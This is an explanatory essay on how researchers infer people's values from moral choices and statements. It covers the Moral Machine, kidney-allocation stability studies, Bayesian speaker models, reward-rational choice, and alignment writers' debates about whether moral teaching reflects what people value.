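Forced choice makes Ana face the trade-off and makes her answer easy to compare with other people's. If she could answer freely, she might say that the car should have had better brakes, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide whom it should hit. However, a forced choice doesn't show whether she thinks the option she rejected would be monstrous or only slightly worse.

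The designers also left out race when they chose which traits to include. Kim and colleagues call this an ethical choice in itself, and point out that it makes the results inaccurate as a description of any culture whose members are racially biased. A model fitted to these answers would give race no weight, but only because the scenarios didn't include it. Someone looking for evidence of what is right could defend leaving out race, but would then have trouble explaining why the designers included social status.

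Awad and colleagues also mention that their scenarios leave out uncertainty. The characters die or survive with certainty, and it is always clear who is a child and who is a doctor. Real cars will more often have to divide a small risk between people they can't identify so well. These results don't directly settle how to divide that risk, because a person who would always save a child from certain death may not want an adult to bear every small risk instead.

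### The same patients, ten times

The Moral Machine draws on about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never see the same one twice, and it can't show whether they would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They asked participants to make 60 of these choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

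The researchers ran two studies. They analysed only participants who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. They measured stability as the share of times a person chose whichever patient she chose more often. The lowest possible score is therefore 50%, and even someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy, and stability on these was at least 99%. Choices on the hard pairs were less stable. In one hard pair from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and their average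 stability was 86%. The figures for the other two hard pairs in that study were similar. In the smaller study, stability on the hard pairs ranged from 90% to 95%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

A person with 86% stability gives her less usual answer about one time in seven. Two of her answers to the same question, picked at random, would differ about a quarter of the time. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar findings for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which between 8% and 20% of participants changed their verdict when asked again.

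Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to alter it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair of patients described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the rest took 9.1. A psychologist studying first reactions may need quick answers, but someone who wants to know what Ana would stand by needs an answer she has thought about. A slow response is poor evidence of thought, though, because the person may simply be torn.

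To test whether people waver over close calls, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices. It gives each feature of a patient a weight β, and predicts the odds of choosing patient A over patient B:

log (probability of A / probability of B) = the sum, over all features, of β × (A's value − B's value).

If the weighted differences add up to zero, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose A. If they add up to 2, it predicts an 88% chance. On the hard pairs, people answered more consistently when the model's total for them was further from zero (a correlation of 0.43). Some of this correlation is built in, because the weights came partly from the same repeated answers. Still, it makes sense that people change their answers most when neither patient seems clearly the better choice.

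This creates a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values, because close calls are also the most informative. Everyone would give the kidney to a patient who does better on every count, so we learn nothing from that choice about how they trade years of life against years of waiting. Wavering may also be consistent if Ana is indifferent between two patients, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to which of them she chooses.

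The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time. The 80% figure is probably too low, because each single-session model had at most 60 answers to learn from, whereas the comparison between people used all of their sessions. Even when simulated participants followed a fixed rule perfectly, their models agreed only 88% or 89% of the time, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency could come from the method.

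Later work on kidney allocation suggests that individuals have settled views of their own that are worth modelling. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also collected choices over two weeks, and found that models of individuals predicted those choices better than models of groups did. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used three of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons in discussions with participants, which can bring out considerations that recorded choices don't show.

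### Real mice and imaginary ones

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people choose differently when they think the harm is real than when it is hypothetical. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

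Among the students who faced real mice, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who imagined them. Both groups had rated ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one to save several. Students who found such sacrifices more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button for imaginary mice. In the group with real mice, the ratings didn't significantly predict who pressed it, although students who approved of sacrifice decided faster and felt less doubt and discomfort.

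The first result is fairly strong evidence that what people say they would do can differ from what they do. The second is weaker than it looks. With each extra point in the rating, the odds of pressing were 2.14 times as high for imaginary mice and 1.35 times as high for real ones. The 95% confidence interval for real mice, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the true effect could be as large for real mice as for imaginary ones. The students who imagined the mice may also have wanted to be consistent, because they had just rated the ten dilemmas, while the others had rated them a week or two earlier.

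It is also unclear how real the danger to the mice seemed to the students. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure there would be no shock. Bostyn and colleagues report that excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students felt very uncomfortable. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, add that this was not the first such comparison, as they had published several themselves.

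When words and actions differ, we shouldn't assume that the actions reveal what a person values. Bostyn and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. Those people may have judged correctly that the harm was wrong and then given in to temptation. A student with 20 seconds to decide while an experimenter stands behind her may also do something she later regrets. A calm answer to an imaginary question could therefore be better evidence of what someone thinks she ought to do, even though a real choice is better evidence of what she will do. Bostyn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that research on hypothetical judgements was still crucial.

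### Interviews about what people pay attention to

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about their values and the participants then compare the results. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

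In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant then said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer, which ran on the language model GPT-4, asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask what she paid attention to in similar choices of her own, when she had lived by this value, or whom she admired for living by it.

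GPT-4 then checks that the criteria matter to her for their own sake and writes them on a "values card", which she can edit until she is satisfied. The cards are much more specific than single words, so two people who both say that they value honesty could hold different cards. One card about honesty tells a person to look for doubts about her claim that come from the limits of her methods, and another tells her to notice whether her words feel true in her body.

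Participants then compare cards. GPT-4 writes a story about a fictional person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and the participant says whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. Each participant judges three stories. If a majority agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

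The resulting network is the moral graph. To find the best values in it, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. If some people think value A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, D also gets some credit from A's comparison with B. A simple vote count would not give D that credit.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Half finished within 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a card, and the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. The researchers report that 89% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

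They also looked for signs that the method picks out people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers one value on one question, and that value came up in only 22% of those conversations.

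Another test was less informative. Participants approved of cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but the cards could also be so agreeable that people would accept them for almost any question.

The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to present each change as an improvement, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by giving a second group the same story told backwards by the model, from the supposedly wiser value to the other. If that group also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

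The interview can also change the subject. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" has made a claim about abortion, but the interviewer treats it as a slogan and asks about choices she has made. The advice on her card may end up being that a girl considering an abortion should talk to people with more experience of life. That may be what she cares about most when advising someone, but she may also have meant exactly what she said, in which case the card leaves out her moral judgement. People who started with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else, which suggests that they didn't mind, but a person can like a summary that omits something she believes.

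### Warning signs in a data set

The easiest problem to check for is people changing their answers. A researcher can repeat a few questions some days later in a different order, including close calls, since almost everyone is consistent about easy cases. Averaging over many people hides this instability without removing it. If 53% of answers favour one patient, and individuals give their less usual answer one time in seven, a second survey of the same people could easily favour the other patient.

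Researchers can detect effects of wording by randomly splitting participants into two halves and giving each half a different version of a question. Philosophers' choices changed greatly when a question described deaths instead of lives saved, so researchers shouldn't assume that the public is immune. Some changes of wording also change what is being asked. Boerstler and colleagues asked who should get the kidney, whereas Bostyn and colleagues asked students whether they would press the button. These are different kinds of question, because someone can honestly say that she would do something she thinks she shouldn't.

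Researchers can record indecision only if participants can express it. A high rate of "can't decide" might mean that the options are nearly tied, that participants want to know more about the patients, or that they object to the question, for example because they refuse to rank people by social status. A researcher who forces all of them to choose will record some arbitrary choices as values, so it is worth asking people why they couldn't decide.

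The last warning sign is a verdict that contradicts the reason given for it. The Moral Machine let visitors say how much each factor mattered to them, but Awad and colleagues did not analyse these statements. Suppose a visitor says age should make no difference, then spares the younger characters in 11 of 12 dilemmas about age. Someone who ignored age would spare them at least 11 times only about 0.3% of the time. She might be wrong about her own values, or seeing a picture of a child might lead her to break a principle she holds. The researcher can't tell which from the clicks alone, but can show her the pattern and ask whether she wants to give up the principle or take back the clicks.

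## Inferring a speaker's values from a moral statement

Suppose Ana has thought about the footbridge case and said that pushing the man would be wrong. A researcher who wants to know what she values has to consider how likely she would have been to say this if she valued one thing, and how likely if she valued another. Bayes' rule gives the formula:

P(V | S) ∝ P(S | V) × P(V)

S is the fact that Ana made the statement, and V is a hypothesis about what she values. P(V) is the probability the researcher gave the hypothesis before Ana spoke, and P(V | S) is the probability it should have afterwards. P(S | V) is the probability that Ana would make the statement if the hypothesis were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The researcher multiplies the two probabilities on the right for every hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up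 to 1.

P(S | V) comes from a speaker model, an account of how a person's values, beliefs and social situation produce what she says. Any inference from a statement to the speaker's values requires one. Even a researcher who takes Ana at her word is using a speaker model, in which people always say what they think.

### The footbridge case with invented numbers

Consider two hypotheses:

- A: Ana cares only about the number of deaths.
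- B: Ana also objects to using a person as a means.

These figures are illustrative. The researcher starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. If people speak sincerely, someone who cares only about deaths (A) might still call pushing wrong with probability 0.1, perhaps because she misread the question. Someone who also objects to using people (B) might call it wrong with probability 0.9. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for B. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.90.

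Now suppose people are afraid of seeming callous, so that even someone who cares only about deaths says "wrong" with probability 0.7. The figure for B stays at 0.9. The products become 0.35 and 0.45, and the probability of B rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. The researcher therefore learns almost nothing from the same statement by Ana.

If Ana had said that pushing was fine, her answer would have been good evidence in both situations. It would raise the probability of A to 0.90 if people are sincere. If they fear seeming callous, it would still raise it to 0.75, because few people would risk saying it unless they believed it. Under social pressure, an unpopular answer can be much stronger evidence of a speaker's values than a popular one.

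Moral statements also depend on the speaker's factual beliefs. Suppose everyone is sincere, but three people in ten doubt that the man's body would stop the trolley, and they all call pushing wrong for that reason. The probability of hearing "wrong" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 under A and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 under B. Ana's statement raises the probability of B to 0.72. The researcher could infer more about her values by asking her whether she thinks pushing would work.

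A more serious problem is that the right hypothesis may not be on the list. Perhaps Ana doesn't mind using a person as a means but objects to laying hands on him. Call this hypothesis C, and suppose people who fit it also say "wrong" with probability 0.9. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, her statement leaves B and C at 0.47 each, and no number of further questions about the footbridge will separate them.

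The loop case could separate B and C, because it uses the man's body without anyone touching him. If Ana says that diverting the trolley is fine there, and B and C predict this answer with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, then C rises to 0.82 and B falls to 0.09. The researcher who never thought of C would have remained 90% confident in B.

Many statements that are each weak evidence of a value can together be strong evidence if the speakers share that value. Suppose ten people either all care only about deaths or all also object to using a person, and each independently says that pushing is wrong. If they are sincere, each statement multiplies the odds on B by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so ten multiply them by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If they fear seeming callous, each statement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.7, so ten multiply them by about 12. If all ten are sincere but are repeating one source, such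 as a newspaper column, they count as one statement and multiply the odds by 9.

The figure of 3.5 billion also assumes we are certain that people are sincere. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten fear seeming callous. If they care only about deaths, the chance that all ten say "wrong" is then about 0.01 × 0.7^10, or 0.00028. If they also object to using people, the chance is 0.9^10, or 0.35. The ten statements then favour B by only about 1,200 to 1.

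### Treating a statement as a choice

A researcher still needs a way to get figures like 0.1 and 0.9. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a general method, which they developed for robots that learn what people want. They treat any informative human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she preferred having it stop to whatever it was about to do.

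Their model gives the probability that a person will choose option c:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / the sum, over every available option c′, of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The reward function r scores each course of robot behaviour by how good it is from the person's point of view. Because r can't be applied directly to a sentence or a button press, the grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. Using this model of her choices as P(S | V), the robot can update its beliefs about r with Bayes' rule.

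The meaning of a statement depends partly on what else the speaker could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But if the person had wanted that, she would have told it not to move, so she probably wants it to go somewhere by land. Similarly, if Ana says "I wouldn't do it" when she could as easily have said "It's wrong", she may disapprove only mildly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that wrongly guesses which options a person had may draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants.

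Grounding a moral statement is harder than grounding an instruction. "Avoid the rug" picks out the paths that don't cross the rug, but "Pushing is wrong" might pick out a world in which Ana doesn't push, one in which nobody does, or one in which people who push get punished. Praise and blame can also depend on what the speaker expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so a punishment could mean only that the robot had done worse than expected.

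The recipe also shows how to include social pressure in the footbridge calculation. When there are two options, a fear of seeming callous acts as an extra reward for saying "wrong" and multiplies the odds of saying it by a fixed factor. If the fear raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7 for someone who cares only about deaths, it changes her odds from 1:9 to 7:3, a factor of 21. For someone who also objects to using people, the same fear would raise the odds from 9:1 to 189:1, or a probability of 0.995. Ana's statement would then raise the probability of B to 0.59 instead of 0.56. This difference is small, and it matters more that the researcher has had to specify how the fear affects every kind of speaker.

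Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. This is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward function is known. Ten people repeating one newspaper column would violate that condition. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a mistaken model of people may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### How much other people count

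Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use a similar choice rule to explain how a child might learn morality from a limited number of adults' decisions and judgements. They concentrate on how people trade off one person's welfare against another's. In their model, the utility of an outcome for person i is

U_i = (1 − γ_i) × R_i + γ_i × the sum, over every other person j, of α_ij × R_j

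R_i is i's own welfare, γ_i is how much i cares about others compared with herself, and α_ij is how much she cares about j in particular. A child could not learn α_ij separately for every pair of people, so the model builds it from general principles:

α_ij = φ_ij + the sum, over the principles p, of w_ip × f_p(i, j)

Each principle concerns a relationship, such as being kin, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, or both being people. The function f_p(i, j) is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 if they don't. The weight w_ip is how much the relationship matters to i, and φ_ij represents any special feeling i has for j. If Ana gives kin a weight of 0.3 and everybody a weight of 0.1, her cousin gets a total of 0.4 and a stranger gets 0.1. A child who has worked out Ana's weights can predict how she will treat a cousin the child has never met.

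The model also assumes that the weights of people in one group cluster around a group average. The learner estimates the average and the individual weights together, so it learns something about the rest of the group by watching one member.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. In some choices, a person could give up some welfare so that someone else gained more. In others, the person decided which of two people should receive a benefit. The learner was given 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of these choices, mostly made by its own relatives and group. Its estimates of the weights quickly became accurate for the people it observed most, but stayed very uncertain for the other group. It was also slow to infer which pairs of people had helped each other, and made more mistakes about them.

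These results show that the inference can succeed when the speaker model is right, because the researchers used no data from real people and generated the choices with the same rule that the learner used to interpret them. The rule also treats a judgement exactly like an action, so the learner cannot represent someone who praises generosity but never gives anything away.

Some evidence is ambiguous even when speakers are honest. A man who helps a few members of another group might care about everyone, or mostly about his own group and a few friends outside it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the second possibility to the excuse "Some of my best friends are black!" In the model, his kindness could come from a general weight w or from a few special feelings φ.

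The hypotheses also exclude principles of the form "do not X, whatever the consequences", which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave to future work. Hypothesis B about the footbridge is most naturally read as such a principle, so their learner couldn't infer it. If Ana condemned pushing a stranger, the learner would have to attribute her answer to noise or to some special concern for the man. The researchers do suggest that a statement such as "Family comes first!" could serve as a constraint requiring the weight on kin to exceed the others.

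Learning what other people value doesn't determine what the learner should value, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat that as a separate step. Their learner moves towards the values of people it cares about, and also adjusts its principles to fit its feelings about particular individuals. In one of their examples, a father who is hostile to gay people discovers that his child is gay, and then gives less weight to the division between groups. In simulations where a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles predominated after three generations. When only 5% did, very little changed.

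Both processes affect what we can infer from moral statements. People who learned a value from the same parent may each hold it sincerely, but their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone outside their circle values. The father's old remarks are evidence of values he has since given up.

### Predicting five answers from eight

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to real answers from the Moral Machine website. It describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the characters saved are old, female or doctors. As in the model of the kidney choices, the weighted features are added up, and the total is called the visitor's utility for the outcome. If U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, the model predicts that the visitor will swerve with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)).

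For example, suppose a visitor gives every person a weight of 1 and every child an extra 0.5. If swerving saves two children and staying saves three adults, both outcomes are worth 3 and the model predicts a 50% chance of swerving. If the extra weight is 1 instead, swerving is worth 4, U is 1, and the predicted chance rises to 73%.

The 13 answers from one session are too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. So the model again assumes that weights cluster around a group average, and it also estimates which weights tend to be correlated. For instance, someone who gives extra weight to infants probably gives extra weight to pregnant women too.

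Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took 130,000 decisions from 10,000 visitors. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. For comparison, they tested two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. The full model's predictions improved as the sample grew, which they credit to both its individual weights and its group structure. The individual model's predictions didn't improve, because one visitor's answers had no effect on its estimates for another.

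They also analysed how long 1,727 visitors in the United States took to make 22,451 judgements. People answered faster when the model gave one option a higher probability of being chosen. This fits the idea that people hesitate when they value the options almost equally, as some participants in the kidney study seemed to do. Response times could therefore help in inferring a person's values, since a quick answer suggests that one option seemed much better to them.

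This is better evidence than a simulation, but only that the model predicts clicks. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues refer to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham when they introduce their utility function. Bentham used "utility" to mean something good in itself, such as happiness. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out, however, that a fitted utility measures only what someone prefers. The model also can't represent every moral principle. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports an expanded model of Moral Machine choices that adds two moral principles to the weights, because research suggests that people don't decide by adding up utilities alone.

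More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily reveal what people value. If one visitor spares children on principle and another does so against her own principles, the model will give both visitors the same weights, even though the second would call her clicks a mistake.

### The same behaviour with different values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough to separate a person's values from her mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her rationality, weaknesses and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

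Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values.

Here is a small example. Ana eats a slice of cake every afternoon, and every evening she says that she shouldn't have. All of these explanations predict exactly what she does and says:

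| What Ana values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Her health | She gives in when she sees cake, and speaks sincerely later. |
| Cake, and seeming disciplined | She gets what she wants on both counts. |
| Nothing | She eats and speaks out of habit. |
| Being ill | She plans and speaks as if she valued her health, and gives in to cake just as the first Ana does. |

The last explanation reverses both the values and the planner of the first. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same.

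Most of us would call the last two explanations absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. "She values nothing and does this" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is among the simplest explanations available. The explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the original, because adding two minus signs takes very little code.

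These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The main conclusion doesn't need this claim, because even if the sensible explanation were as simple as its rivals, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

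### Whether moral statements supply what is missing

Ana's remark that she shouldn't have eaten the cake does not settle which part of her behaviour was the mistake, even though it seems to. The remark is also something she does, and the second explanation in the table accounts for it as a way of seeming disciplined. Asking her more questions would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including everything she would say.

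To infer values from statements, the observer has to assume something about how the two are related. For example, the observer might assume that people who calmly describe what they care about are usually sincere and usually right, which would favour the first explanation of Ana's behaviour over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish them.

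The figures 0.1 and 0.9 in the footbridge calculation already contained such an assumption. Someone who believed that people say the reverse of what they think would swap them, and the same statement would then raise the probability of A to 0.90. So moral statements don't supply the missing assumption, but they are evidence it can be applied to. An observer who assumed that people are honest about their values, but only watched Ana eat, would still learn nothing about whether she regretted it.

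Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can simply rely on people's own assessments. People's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and many people are blind to some of their own biases. In one study, some participants changed their minds after researchers argued with them about which choice in a puzzle was rational. If Ana would describe her values differently after a different conversation, it isn't obvious which description to use.

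This instability is a good reason not to treat every self-description as final. But no ordinary change in question order would lead Ana to say she wants to be ill, so if we assume she is usually sincere, her statements could still rule out the most absurd explanations. They help much less with fine distinctions, such as how many years of life she would trade for cake.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These aims are opposites, but we could tell which one she had if we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on his manner. To see that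 in her brain, we would first have to know which activity represented the cards, and that takes assumptions too.

Another reply is that needing an assumption is not unusual. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past, yet we still accept astronomers' predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must already share some of the kinds of assumptions an AI system would need. They also mention a promising method that starts by assuming people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts that assumption to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

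The comparison with the sunrise is fair up to a point. Astronomers who make a bad assumption about the sun can discover the mistake when their predictions fail. But all four explanations of Ana's cake-eating predict her behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who chose the wrong one couldn't discover the mistake from her behaviour.

### Whether there is one set of values to find

So far the discussion has assumed that Ana has certain values and that the difficulty is finding them. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, denies that a person has one true set of values to be found. In his view, anyone who describes a person as having values has already made some choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. Two observers who choose differently may describe the same person differently without either being wrong about the facts.

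If Steiner is right, the probability of 0.90 for hypothesis B is at most a comparison between two descriptions of Ana within one way of modelling people, not the probability of having found her true values. The theorem would also be less surprising, because there would be no hidden fact that choosing the simplest description could miss. Steiner would judge a description by the standards people themselves use, including their opinions about which of their reactions express what they care about and which are only bias.

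This standard is enough to reject the claim that Ana values being ill, because she and everyone who knows her would reject it. But it still relies on a bridge premise, that a system should act on whichever description people endorse. Many people would find this premise reasonable.

Steiner's view is most plausible where a person has never had to make up her mind. Ana may be sure that pushing is wrong without having a settled opinion on whether it is wrong because it uses the man or because it involves laying hands on him. If a researcher asks her about the loop case, she may form an opinion on the spot, and a different question might have led her to a different one. A researcher who reports that opinion as what she valued all along would partly be reporting an effect of the interview.

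## When what people call good differs from what they value

Ana's parents and teachers taught her what to call right and wrong long before any researcher interviewed her. Her answer about the footbridge may therefore reflect their teaching more than anything she cares about. John Wentworth (2025) argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that what people call good often differs from what they value. Wentworth writes about AI alignment, where people commonly use "human values" and "goodness" interchangeably.

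### Yearning and teaching

Wentworth suggests finding out what you value by imagining things and noticing which ones fill you with longing, a feeling he calls "yumminess". His list includes a mathematical theory of how minds work inside, a great night of dancing and, less strongly, sitting alone on his balcony watching the city. The method is fallible, since people sometimes think they value a thing highly and later realise they hardly do. When he first imagines the mathematical theory, he feels a mild aversion, because he has tried to build one and failed. The longing comes only when he puts that aside and pictures the finished theory.

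Wentworth learned about goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films, which told him that it was good to share and to obey, and not to steal or pick his nose. He thinks people spread such messages for several reasons. Rules against theft help people trust one another, so everyone has a reason to teach them. People who are easily disgusted want the rest of us to be cleaner. Respect for elders makes children easier to manage, and other messages are political. Wentworth uses "goodness" to mean whatever people tell one another to value. He calls it a "memetic egregore", roughly a body of ideas that spreads from mind to mind as if it were alive.

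What people value overlaps with what they call good. Deep love for a child or a partner is a large part of both for many people. But the two can conflict. Many societies have taught that men shouldn't be attracted to men, and this teaching rarely removes the attraction. A gay man in such a society may come to feel ashamed, or hide his feelings and end up alone with them.

Suppose this man says that sex between men is wrong. If he would have said so regardless of his desires, an observer can learn from the statement what his society teaches, but not what he wants. An observer who took it as a report of his desires would get them backwards. The same problem affects any moral statement that people would make regardless of what they wanted, such as that stealing is wrong.

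### What to keep of taught morality

Wentworth advises people to check whether each piece of morality their parents taught them is useful before discarding it. Such morality has survived a long process of selection, and some of it serves a person's own values in the long run even when it frustrates them today. He imagines Albert, who notices that goodness doesn't match his own values and decides to do whatever appeals to him at the moment. If Albert has little empathy, he cheats people whenever it is convenient and is then surprised when they exclude him. If he is bad at planning, he is broke in a few years. If he ignores authority or hygiene, he may end up in prison or very ill.

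He still wants to discard the package. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, written nine days later, he compares it to a religion. An atheist can support laws against theft and murder without accepting the whole Bible or claiming that the Israelites were right to kill every man, woman and child in Jericho. A commenter asked how one picks out the good parts, and pointed out that belief systems become dominant by outcompeting others, so a selection of the nicest parts might not survive.

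Another commenter thought that Wentworth had underestimated what the teaching does for other people. Albert always ends up worse off in the examples, but a more careful Albert could gain by cheating other people. Wentworth replied that most people don't enjoy hurting others. The commenter answered that people have gloried in wars of conquest and lived comfortably with slavery, and that much of our empathy comes from generations of moral teaching. Wentworth responded that taught goodness doesn't reliably favour cooperation either. The commenter conceded that there were exceptions, but said his sense of what is good often tracked what would be good for others, while his yearnings mostly tracked what would be good for himself.

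If that is true of many people, it matters a good deal for value inference. A researcher who ignored Ana's moral statements and recorded only her longings would see her as fairly selfish and miss a concern for others that she may act on every day.

Anyone who infers values has to decide what counts as evidence of them. Wentworth also says he would be "real damn paranoid" about basing that decision on what people have been taught is good. His caution is understandable, because if an AI system took people's moral statements as the final word on their values, whoever was best at spreading moral messages would in effect choose the system's aims. But the decision to count yearning instead is also normative, and observation can't establish that it is right. One commenter complained that Wentworth gives no reason why yearning should determine what anybody does, and proposed that people's actions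 should also depend on principles, promises, laws, duties and debate, along with feelings.

### Norms that people have made their own

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth's division leaves something out. He distinguishes social norms that a person has internalised, social norms that she hasn't, and desires that don't depend on any norm. He describes a 12-year-old girl who is sure that a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful, because older teenagers and celebrities dress that way. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. She also likes to arrange her pillows a particular way at night, which she has never discussed with anyone. Her taste in clothes came from other people, as the lecture on kindness did, but she is deeply enthusiastic about it and would be insulted to be told she was only copying.

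Wentworth agreed that such a taste can be a real part of her values. He said it depends on whether the clothes themselves arouse the longing. If she is mostly anxious about what her friends will think, or longs for them to like her, she values being liked by them and not the clothes. He wanted to contrast people who genuinely long for a thing with people who try to value it, or tell themselves they do, because others say they should.

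This answer gives up much of the original contrast. A commenter pointed out that Wentworth had defined values by how they feel and goodness by where it comes from, which is like dividing computers into laptops and those that run Unix, when many are both. So even if Ana learned from her parents not to use people as a means, that doesn't show she is merely repeating the norm. If she feels horror at the thought of pushing the man, the norm is presumably hers by Wentworth's revised test.

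A person can also hold a norm without feeling any yearning to act on it. One commenter has considered the value "help sick friends" and endorses it. When he thinks about buying groceries for a sick friend and leaving them on the doorstep, he feels no yearning and mostly finds the errand annoying. He thinks it would be odd to conclude that helping isn't one of his values.

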